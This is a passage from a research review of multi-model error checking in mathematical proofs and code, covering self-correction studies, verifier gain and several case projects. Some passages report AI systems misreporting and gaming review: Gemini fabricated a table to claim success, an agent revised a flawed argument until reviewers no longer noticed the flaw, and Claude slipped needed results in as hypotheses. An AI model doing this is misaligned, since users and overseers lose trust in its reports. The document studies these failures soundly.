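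For two models that are right half the time, the same calculation gives 35%, close to the chance level of a third. Faulty answer keys can therefore make agreement seem to rise with accuracy even when the models' real errors are independent. This weakens the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, though measuring by how much would require an audit of the leaderboards.

Researchers audited the answer key for the Fermi estimates and flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having a wrong answer. Removing those items changed the models' shared error on each item by only about 5%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main source of the correlation in these estimates.

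Wrong answer keys could affect Chen's result more, because it rests on 17 questions that all the models failed, and all the models are very likely to fail a question with a wrong key. If the keys to five of the 17 were wrong, the true rate of total failure would be about 3.7% instead of 5.2%. Checking the 17 by hand could settle this. Automatic grading can cause similar errors. An early version of Chen's program misread long answers and got Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, so Chen regraded all the answers.

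Multiple-choice tests inflate agreement in another way. The chance level of a third applies only if all three wrong answers are equally tempting, but people who write tests usually try to include a plausible mistake. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the others, two independent models will agree with probability 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% when both are wrong, which is not far below the 60% on HELM. The tempting option may still reflect a real weakness that the models share, but two models that choose it need not have learnt the mistake from the same source.

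Multiple choice has the opposite effect on how often *all* the models fail, because in a large group at least one will usually guess right. Chen tested this with graduate-level science questions, 79 of which models had answered both with and without the options shown. All the models failed on ten of these (12.7%) without the options, and on essentially none with them. Average accuracy also fell without the options, from 66% to 51%. A panel of five models graded the free-form answers, so some of the ten could be grading errors.

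Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how similar two models' mistakes are, but they also hide the questions that no model can answer. Reviewing a proof is more like answering a question without options, because the reviewer isn't given a list of possible faults to choose from.

### Answering a question and reviewing a proof

Even a perfect measure of how often two models agree on answers would not show how often they miss the same fault as reviewers, because a reviewer reads the finished work and can recognise a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues note that some solutions are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model that cannot find the smallest circle around three points may still see that a proposed circle leaves one of them out.

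A reviewer can also miss a fault without having a false belief. It may overlook one line in a long file, or stop after reporting three other problems. Such misses should vary from session to session, so another review will often catch the fault. But a reviewer that shares the misconception behind a fault will miss it however carefully it reads.

Evidence about models as judges is more relevant to review than evidence about models answering questions, because a judge assesses someone else's work. Goel and colleagues' judges were too generous to models like themselves, and the nine judges mentioned in the previous section had an average error correlation of 0.39. But a judge gives one verdict on a short answer, whereas a critic has to find each fault and say where it is. Song's preprint is closer to this kind of review, because it counted the planted errors that two reviewers both found.

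To measure the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, someone could plant 100 errors of several kinds and run each role many times in fresh sessions. The share of sessions in which the critic misses error *x* estimates θ_A(*x*), and the share for the adversary estimates θ_B(*x*). Multiplying the two for each error and averaging over all the errors gives the expected share that both roles miss. For two critics, counting how often two different sessions miss the same error is better than squaring the estimated miss rate, because squaring exaggerates the overlap when there are few sessions.

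The same data would show which errors no session in any role found. These errors matter most, but they are the hardest to plant because whoever writes them has to think of them first. If a language model writes them, it may leave out the kinds of mistakes it cannot detect.

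## Whether the gain comes from the role, the fresh session or the different model

Handing an artefact from the model that wrote it to a separate critic changes up to five things at once. The critic has new instructions, works in a fresh session, may be a different model, may be a better reviewer, and usually sees different material. Any of these could explain why it finds an error that the first model missed. Knowing which change helped is useful because a new instruction costs almost nothing, while a stronger model can make every review much more expensive.

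### A second look by the same model

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model answers a question, then reviews and revises its answer in the same conversation without any new information. Only the instructions change. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this made the models of the time less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because asking it to look for problems often led it to replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one.

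Huang and colleagues traced gains that other researchers had reported to extra information given to the model during revision. Some experiments used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's score on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the answer key and fell slightly without it. In another experiment, on a writing task, the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. A checklist could produce a misleading gain in the same way, since a formaliser that had the checklist from the start might have avoided the errors that the critic later found.

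Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and counted separately the wrong answers they repaired and the right answers they spoiled. If *a* is the accuracy before revision, *r* the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

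One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers to the word problems and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points from 79.5%. At the same rates, a model that started above 92% would lose accuracy because it would have so few wrong answers to repair. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31. A length limit cut off many of its chains of reasoning, so it might do better without the limit. Across all the models and three kinds of task, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases.

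A score can also stay the same because the review does nothing. OLMo-3-7B had 533 of 1,319 answers right both before and after its review. It voted to keep 869 answers, and a default rule kept another 432.

Self-correction works best when the model can easily check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on logic puzzles in which a model must choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a set of conditions. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, and the small net gain was not significant.

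Stav and colleagues did not compare a second look with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Their results suggest that a second look is worthwhile for a formaliser when it can test something, such as whether an inequality holds at *p* = 1, but is less promising for deciding what the claim's author meant.

### The same model in a fresh session

A fresh session presents the artefact as someone else's work. *Self-Correction Bench* isolates the second change by placing the same wrong text either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Its measure is

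blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that corrects 60% of the user's errors would correct only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models were often able to correct the error but did not do so without the added word.

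Reasoning models show little of this blind spot. On word problems with inserted errors, Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of 68.9%. A version trained on examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had one of −3.1%, which means it did slightly better when the errors were in its own reply. A fresh session may therefore help current reasoning models less than it helped older models.

The benefit also looks smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. *Self-Correction Bench* showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, presenting the errors as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case a new session would not help.

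### Ten kinds of review on the same artefacts

Song's preprint compares fresh sessions and different models on the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude and three outside models reviewed them under ten conditions. Each condition had three rounds covering all 30 artefacts, for a total of 900 sessions.

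Song ranks the conditions by *F1*, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A reviewer that found every error but was right in only 5% of its reports would have an F1 of 9.5%.

| Reviewer | Session | Sees the original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
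| GPT-5.4 | Fresh | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fresh | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fresh | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fresh | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
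| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original, second review | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song tested the other nine conditions against Claude in a fresh session without the request. Only the last row differed significantly. Asking Claude to check again in the same conversation made its review worse. GPT-5.4's 3.7-point lead over Claude in a fresh session was not significant, but this does not show that the two are equally good.

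The fresh session made little visible difference. Claude scored 27.1% in the original session, which included the request, and 28.6% in a fresh session without it. In a fresh session with the request, Claude scored 23.8%. Leaving out the request seemed to help the two Gemini models slightly and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, but Song did not test these changes for significance.

The largest gap between outside models that saw the request was 8.3 points, between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is wider than the range among the four Claude conditions, so switching models seems to give no advantage if the new model is a weak reviewer.

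The best reviewer also depended on the artefact. Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, it scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. All six conditions with outside models did better on tutorials than all four with Claude. But about 9% of the outside models' false reports came from gaps in their own knowledge, according to Song's keyword count, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist.

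### What the second model added

In the first round, Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Neither was given the request. Two rounds by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This 14-point difference was significant and looks like strong evidence for using a different model.

However, GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude rounds combined. Claude's three rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the pair that reached 64 consisted of the best round and one of the others. The second reviewer in the mixed pair was therefore a different model that also found far more errors than the second Claude round.

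A calculation with Song's counts shows how much this matters. Claude's first round missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4's missed 86. If those misses were independent, the two would together find

1 − (94/150) × (86/150) = 64.1%.

They found 56.7%, so they missed more of the same errors than they would have if their misses were independent. Assuming independence, the expected share for the two Claude rounds is 53% if the second was the one that found 37 errors, and 49% if it was the one that found 29. Replacing that second round with GPT-5.4's would raise the expected share by 11 to 15 points under the same assumption. The actual rise was 14 points, so GPT-5.4's better performance in that round could account for all of it.

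Song's comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews is more informative, because the mixed pair replaces one of those reviews with one from a model that usually finds fewer errors on its own. On the 29 artefacts with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%), and one review by each model found 82 (56.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3 percentage points. The mixed pair may be better, but the experiment is too small to establish that. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

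Song also ran the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of older models' attempts to detect errors. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one from a different model changed the share of errors found by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviewers only had to classify each response as containing an error or not.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the preprint, which has only one author, Song, and has not been peer-reviewed. Both totals came from some of the best rounds. Across all the rounds, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The program that matched reports to planted errors could credit a report for naming the right line even if it described a different problem, and nobody checked the program's decisions by hand.

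Language could have affected the count too. The artefacts and the descriptions of the errors are in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round are in English. The program compares words, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct reports.

The Claude records are also weaker than the others. They are structured summaries without the model's raw output, and Song excluded one round because most of its reports appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining Claude records are unverified. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was. None of its reports mention the answer files, but it may still have had access to them.

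### Checking its own family and other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) kept the instructions and the session the same and changed only the models. It tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, on subjects from Sudoku to social science. A *solver* model answered each question, and a *verifier* model judged whether the answer was right. The instructions always presented the answer as a student's, so a verifier that was too lenient towards its own work was not reacting to being told it had written the answer.

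Their main measure is *verifier gain*. Suppose the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. The gain is the increase in accuracy that this would eventually bring:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy.

If the solver is right with probability *a*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

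share of accepted answers that are right = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

For example, suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%, are right, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepted 60% of wrong answers instead, the gain would fall to 9 points. A verifier that accepts every answer produces no gain, even though 90% of its verdicts are right when the solver is right 90% of the time.

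Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, a little larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Models that solved the questions better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already do much of their checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

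Among pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models tended to write similar solutions, and the gains were smaller. This fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that judges score models like themselves too highly. The result also suggests choosing a critic for how differently it solves problems, rather than for who developed it. ICLR lists a version of the study as *Beyond Solving*, whose abstract reports the same advantage for verification between families.

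The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of a different family from the effect of a difference in ability. Each verifier's result for other families is an average over many solvers, and most of those solvers are weaker than a strong verifier, so their mistakes are probably easier for it to spot than its own. The families also overlap, because all four DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models with further training, and this probably makes the advantage of a different family look smaller than it is.

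### The verifier's ability

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Mind the Gap* how large the effect of ability can be within one model family. (This Song did not write the preprint on second reviewers.) They measured the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. When the filter accepts or rejects each answer, this is essentially the same as verifier gain.

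The table shows the gap, in percentage points, on school word problems for four sizes of Qwen-2, measured in billions of parameters (B). The verifiers explained their reasoning and scored each answer.

| Model that wrote the answers | Verifier 0.5B | Verifier 1.5B | Verifier 7B | Verifier 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
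| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The gap generally grows as the verifier gets larger and shrinks as the writer gets larger. Using the smallest model to filter the largest model's answers gave worse results than using no filter, because the smallest model rejected too many good answers.

The largest model gained 2.3 points by checking its own answers and an average of 14.0 by checking those of the three smaller models. The smaller models make mistakes that are easier to find, and all four models belong to the same family, so we can't conclude from these averages alone that the model favours its own work. Differences in how easy mistakes are to find could also account for some of the advantage that Lu and colleagues found between families.

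How much a stronger verifier helps depends on the kind of error. On factual questions, models gained less than one point from filtering their own answers at every size tested, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the right answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained substantially. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17.0 points. A critic may therefore be good at finding a step that does not follow, but much worse at noticing that a cited theorem does not exist.

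### Changing only the instructions

If the role itself matters, one model with different instructions should find different errors. Zhang tested this by giving 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to reading-comprehension questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while forceful instructions to change the answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

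Song and colleagues found better evidence for combining instructions. They had Qwen-1.5 7B judge the same answers in three ways: by labelling them "correct" or "incorrect", by reasoning before giving a yes-or-no verdict, and by reasoning before giving a score. The correlations between the three sets of judgements were only 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only answers that passed several of these checks improved accuracy in nearly every case.

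Some of that disagreement must be due to chance, because the model judged each answer only once in each way. Requiring two approvals is also stricter than requiring one, and it might have helped even if both had come from the same prompt. A fair test would compare using two different instructions with using the better one twice.

The closest test of roles like these is a small security audit in Song's preprint. Three models examined two C programs, each time as an attacker, a defender or an architect concerned with the overall design. When the same model switched perspective, an average of 22.8% of the problems found from either perspective were found from both. The average overlap was lower, at 15.2%, when different models took the same perspective.

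This suggests that changing the model produces more distinct findings than changing the role, but nobody checked whether the findings were real. Reviews by two models will also overlap little if the models invent different problems. The audit also did not report how much two reviews by the same model with the same instructions overlap, so the effect of the role could be smaller than it looks.

### A mixture or more samples from one model

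Using several models can help simply because the system makes several attempts, so a comparison should give one model the same number of attempts. On school word problems, Huang and colleagues found that a vote over nine separate answers from GPT-3.5 was right 88.2% of the time, while a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that also used nine responses was right 83.0%.

Weaker models can make a vote less accurate, as the experiments by Nogueira and colleagues and by Chen showed, but in a review they can still find errors that a stronger model missed. Candidates for the second review are therefore best compared by the share of the *remaining* errors each would find. Suppose a strong reviewer finds 60 of 100 errors, and another session with the same model finds 10 of the other 40. A different model that finds only 45 of the 100 is the better second reviewer if more than 10 of those 45 are among the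 40 that the first reviewer missed. It would find about 18 of the 40 if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, but it might find only six if it mostly found the same easy errors.

In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 29 of the 94 errors that Claude's first round had missed, and another Claude round found eight. Claude's first round found 21 of the 86 errors that GPT-5.4 had missed. Anyone choosing a reviewer this way also has to count its false reports, since each one takes time to dismiss.

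### An experiment to separate the five factors

Separating the effect of a different model from that of a better reviewer requires each model to write artefacts as well as review them. Song had artefacts from Claude only. These invented figures for two models, A and B, show why that is not enough:

| Share of errors found | In A's work | In B's work |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 50% | 60% |
| B reviews | 40% | 38% |

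Switching to a different reviewer appears to lose 10 points when measured only on A's work and to gain 22 when measured only on B's. The average, 6 points, is the benefit of having a different model review the work. If the effects add up, this average cancels out differences in how well A and B review and in how hard their errors are to find.

The full experiment would use a strong and a weak model from each of two families. All four would write artefacts and review everyone's work, so that the effect of ability within a family could be measured too. Each review would also vary three other things:

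- **Instructions:** a general request to find errors, or the instructions for one role.
- **Session:** the artefact alone, or the artefact with the conversation that produced it. A model from another family can read that conversation as well.
- **Information:** with or without the original claim and its source.

This gives eight combinations for each reviewer, or 32 reviews of each artefact. With ten artefacts from each model and three repeats of every review, the experiment needs 3,840 sessions, about four times as many as Song ran. The repeats show how much a second attempt adds when nothing else changes. In some extra sessions, experimenters could tell the reviewer that the artefact is its own work or someone else's, regardless of who wrote it, to separate the effect of seeing the conversation from the effect of recognising its own work.

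The artefacts should include both errors that models made naturally and errors that people planted, and some artefacts should have no errors. People should judge every report without knowing which model or condition produced it.

A smaller version could use only the two strong models, with 20 artefacts and 960 sessions. It would still separate the benefit of a different model from differences in reviewing ability, but it would not measure how much a stronger reviewer from the same family adds.

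## Documented projects that used several models in separate roles

Most published accounts of using several models in separate roles on real work describe a single project with no comparison group. These accounts can't separate the five factors, but they record which errors came up, who noticed them and how long the others went unnoticed.

### Two theorems that their author could not check

Diana Weinhold is an applied economist at the London School of Economics with no training in formal mathematics. Her simulations had suggested that a common rule for buying conservation land, choosing the parcels with the most ecological value per dollar, can protect less than buying the most ecologically valuable parcels regardless of price. If a farmer wants the same land and prices reflect its value to him, the cheap parcels are mostly ones he would never have bought. In April 2026 Weinhold spent about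 two weeks getting language models to prove that the result holds as the number of parcels grows. One theorem covers independent ecological and agricultural values, and the other covers positively correlated ones.

ChatGPT 5.4 Pro planned and wrote most of the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, condensed ten pages of mathematics into half a page of economics, and helped run simulations. Weinhold relayed every message between the two models and added her own reactions. She did this forty to fifty times, and each exchange took between 15 minutes and several hours.

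The two models caught different errors. Claude argued that the value-first rule rescues contested parcels faster than the farmer takes them. Within about ten minutes, ChatGPT pointed out that the farmer speeds up as the best parcels run out. Claude later checked one of ChatGPT's results with routine arithmetic and found that it missed its target by nearly a factor of ten. Weinhold describes both errors as typical. ChatGPT often built elaborate arguments before checking the numbers, and Claude often suggested neat shortcuts that failed once the buyer and the farmer took turns.

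Simulations prevented other errors by ruling out at least five approaches that had looked plausible. ChatGPT asked for a series of these simulations before it started on the proofs. Weinhold's own contributions came from economics. She remarked that the two buying rules "shop in different aisles", and the models turned this into a lemma that became central to the proof.

### Flaws that survived until a hostile audit

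After the first theorem seemed finished, Weinhold told Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as an unforgiving referee. It found the faulty independence assumption mentioned earlier. It also found that the proof relied on approximate constants without guaranteed error bounds, even though the proof's margin was small enough for rounding to matter.

Gemini was much worse at repairing these problems than at finding them. Over six attempts, it repeatedly reported success in output that contradicted itself. In one attempt, the text gave a certified total of 1.472 beside a table whose entries added up to 1.204. According to Weinhold, the code had computed the correct value and Gemini had made up the table. ChatGPT identified the inconsistencies, but a person could have caught this one by adding up the table. Weinhold concluded that crude checks like this were the most reliable ones she had, and someone who can't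 follow a proof can still do them.

Four AI systems then agreed that the calculation needed a human specialist in numerical analysis. Weinhold advertised for one and got no replies. After several days she gave the problem to new ChatGPT and Claude sessions with no record of the earlier failures, and they completed it. The four systems' agreement was therefore poor evidence that they could not do the calculation.

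The most serious flaws surfaced after both theorems seemed complete, when Weinhold had a fresh ChatGPT session search for fatal errors. After reasoning for 54 minutes, it found that the first proof used the time at which the farmer would run out of money without a competitor. With a competitor, his money lasts longer because the competitor buys some of the parcels he would have bought. This error had gone unnoticed for more than forty exchanges, even though every model had the rules of the game from the beginning.

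The auditor also found a false step in the second proof's argument about how costs change when parcels disappear. The auditor's counterexample removed a cheap parcel. When Claude explained this in economic terms, Weinhold replied that "The Farmer would never do that", because he always takes the land most valuable to him. A five-line lemma based on her remark repaired the argument.

The repairs also strengthened the results. The margin of the first theorem rose from 0.018 to 0.046. For the second, the models replaced worst-case bounds with equations for the expected course of the game, which raised the proven advantage of the value-first rule from 0.003 to 0.214. The advantage in the simulations was 0.29.

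The successful auditor was another session of the model that had written the proofs, so finding these flaws did not require a model from a different developer. But the auditor also had new instructions, a complete proof to examine and a lot of time, and we can't tell from Weinhold's account which of these mattered. The false cost argument had survived an earlier audit by Gemini, a different model with equally hostile instructions.

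Weinhold thinks she could have caught the deepest flaws much sooner if Claude had kept putting each step into economic language. Once the proof became very formal, she assumed she had nothing left to contribute, and she estimates that this delayed the work by five or six days. Her experience suggests that retelling a proof in plain words helps, at least when the reader knows the subject.

According to the paper's abstract, no human mathematician had reviewed the proofs, but the conclusion quotes an independent mathematician who looked at them shortly after the project and had a "general feeling" that they were correct, though they relied on brute force. Weinhold doesn't name the mathematician or explain how closely they read the proofs, so their comment is much weaker evidence than a referee's report. She also reports that a newer Claude model later found a symmetry that shortens the proof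 of the first theorem from fifteen pages to three lines.

### Projects in which only models gave a verdict

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems in a test called First Proof. According to Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), the mathematicians kept their own solutions offline until mid-month. *Multi-Agent Strategy for Solving Research-Level Mathematics* (Wolz, 2026) describes an attempt at all ten problems with three models. Claude Opus 4.6 ran numerical experiments where they seemed useful, Gemini 3.0 Pro planned and wrote the proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 reviewed it. Gemini then checked each criticism and revised the proof. For some steps, Wolz also used Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover for Lean.

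The loop had no limit on rounds and ended when ChatGPT reported no critical errors. One prompt required the three most important improvements every time, even if the proof needed fewer. In a companion paper, *Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Wolz proposes a limit on rounds and a list of faults that must block approval, such as a circular argument.

The workflow produced an answer to every problem, but Althofer and Wolz (2026), who used it, call most of the answers "not fully satisfying" in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition*. On 14 February they posted comparisons by ChatGPT and Gemini, two of the models that had worked on the answers, and added some comments of their own. They do not report an independent assessment of each proof.

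Wolz believes that separate roles gave better results than one agent working alone, but gives no figures. The companion paper proposes removing parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributes. None of the proposed tests would replace the three models with one, so they would not show whether using several models helped.

*Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) describes a January 2026 experiment in which models discussed a proposal for *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people want. The proposal is Cox's own and treats alignment as a relationship between people and AI systems instead of a problem of control. Whether it is right is much harder to settle than whether a mathematical proof is correct. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns as proposer and responder in six pairings of 12 messages each. Claude also acted as monitor, rating each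 exchange, and as translator, writing plain-language summaries.

Cox concludes that the models' objections complemented each other. Claude's often concerned how anyone could tell whether an AI system had real values or was only imitating them. The evidence for the other two models is less clear, because the abstract associates Gemini with concerns about scale and GPT-4o with concerns about bias, but the results section quotes Gemini on bias and GPT-4o on scale. Cox also says that all three concerns came up repeatedly with different responders. The experiment had no dialogues between two sessions of the same model, so it can't show whether their objections would have differed just as much.

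The dialogues had no outside check on whether an objection was sound or whether the proposer had answered it. In one dialogue, Gemini began as a critic and ended by calling the proposal a significant advance. It may have been persuaded by good arguments, or it may simply have given in. The monitor's rating is only another model's opinion. Three Claude sessions agreed about what was happening in one excerpt, which shows that Claude was consistent but doesn't show that it was right.

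Messages grew by 42% between the early and middle phases, which Cox also takes as a sign that the discussion deepened. But the prompts for the middle phase asked the models to go into more detail, so longer messages were to be expected. No outside expert had assessed the dialogues, and Claude had helped Cox design the experiment and analyse the results.

One of the few errors with a definite right answer was in the proposal's name, Viral Collaborative Wisdom. In trial runs, the models wrote "Cooperative" 90 times and "Collaborative" three times. The numbers reversed after Cox put the correct name in every prompt. This error was easy to fix because Cox knew the right answer, but Cox had no such answer for the objections.

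### Clawristotle and the proof assistant

Lean checked far more of the work in a project that translated a theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles, into formal mathematics. The theorem describes a steady state in which the plasma's particles have the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, there is no electric field, and the magnetic field is constant. Ilin (2026) reports in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* that Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language and Claude Code turned it into 10,445 lines of Lean. This took ten days in March 2026. Ilin supervised for about 50 hours and wrote no code. Claude's part would have cost about $6,300 at standard prices.

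Claude extracted individual lemmas and sent them to Aristotle, with these results:

| Result | Submissions | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 111 | 9 minutes |
| Disproved | 28 | 29 minutes |
| Returned with gaps | 66 | 5.6 hours |
| Failed or never started | 15 | not given |

Aristotle settled 139 submissions and disproved a fifth of them, which filled part of the adversary's role. Some of the false statements lacked a necessary condition, and others claimed rates of decrease that do not hold for electrical forces. Ilin considers the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs, since they stopped Claude from building on false statements.

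Aristotle could not keep unnecessary assumptions out of the main theorem. When Claude met a difficult step, it tended to add the result it needed as a hypothesis, and by 4 March the theorem had 42 hypotheses. Ilin repeatedly told Claude to prove these facts instead, and the final version has 12 hypotheses. From 7 March, Claude was also instructed to review its own work as a hostile referee trying to reject it. It found false hypotheses, unnecessary assumptions and unused code, and the reviews became part of an automatic loop that ran 122 times.

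Neither the loop nor Ilin caught a mistake in the theorem's definition of smoothness. Ilin had meant functions that can be differentiated any number of times. The Lean code required them to be *analytic*, a stricter condition under which a function equals its own power series near every point. The proof was valid, but it covered fewer cases than he intended.

Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Lean's main library, spotted the problem immediately after Ilin announced the result. He said it was in the only line he had checked, and wondered how many other problems there were. The corrected theorem needs only two or three derivatives, so it is stronger than the version Ilin intended. At the suggestion of Gouëzel and other experts, the project also proved that at least one solution satisfies all 12 hypotheses. Ilin warns that other definitions may contain similar mistakes.

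*Clawristotle* (2026), the project's public code collection, includes a second completed theorem, from algebraic geometry. The project used OpenAI's Codex alongside Claude Code and Aristotle to prove it. The proof has about half as many lines as the first, but it took 35 days and cost about $15,000 at standard prices. The two theorems' subjects are too different for this comparison to show whether adding Codex helped.

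### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) describes a larger system from Google DeepMind in which Gemini models fill all the roles. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user and divides it into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Each line of work ends with a report, which counts as finished only when every reviewing agent approves it. If the reviewers keep objecting, the user receives the report with a warning.

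Epoch AI tested the system on 48 problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI entered the problems itself so that the developers could not see them. The system solved 23, or 48%, the highest score at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%. The system solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, but failed on two that others had.

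This comparison does not show how much the reviewers contributed, because the system also had up to 48 hours per problem, its own search tools and no limit on the amount of text it could generate. The ordinary single-model tests allow Python but limit the amount of text. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system probably cost more to run, and they credit its score to parallel work, review and tools together. Running the system without reviewers on the same computing budget would be more informative. Zheng and colleagues do describe one problem, from an internal test, in which reviewers pointed out several logical errors and the system corrected them. Single models had made similar errors on the same problem.

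The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to solve an open problem about finite groups. A reviewing agent suggested the method behind the proof, and a reviewer also found a gap in the resulting draft. Lackenby read the objection, realised he knew how to fill the gap, and told the system, which then wrote a complete proof. The objection was useful even though no model had repaired the gap, because it showed an expert where to look.

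Requiring every reviewer's approval also caused problems. An agent that could not repair a flawed argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this relatively rare but give no rate. The reviewers stay in the same session from round to round, which may make them easier to satisfy than reviewers who start fresh. In other cases the agents never reached agreement, and their reasoning got worse with each revision.

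Another Google project shows that a model's approval can be weak evidence that a solution is good. In the companion paper, Wolz cites results for Aletheia, a system that attempted 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. After a verifying model filtered the solutions, 200 candidates remained. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully answered the question. Most of the other 50 correct solutions were based on a misreading of the problem, such as an interpretation that made it trivial.

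### What single projects can show

| Project | Who produced the work | Who checked it | External check | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinhold | ChatGPT Pro | Claude as checker; Gemini and a fresh ChatGPT session as hostile auditors | Simulations | Informal opinion from one unnamed mathematician |
| Wolz | Gemini, with experiments by Claude | ChatGPT | Numerical experiments; Lean for selected steps | None reported |
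| Ilin | Gemini for the proof, Claude for the Lean code | Claude as hostile reviewer; Aristotle | Lean for the whole proof | Comments from Lean experts |
| Cox | Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o as proposer | One of the other two as responder; Claude as monitor | None | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini agents | Gemini reviewers | Software tests; benchmark answers | Epoch AI ran the benchmark; users checked some proofs |

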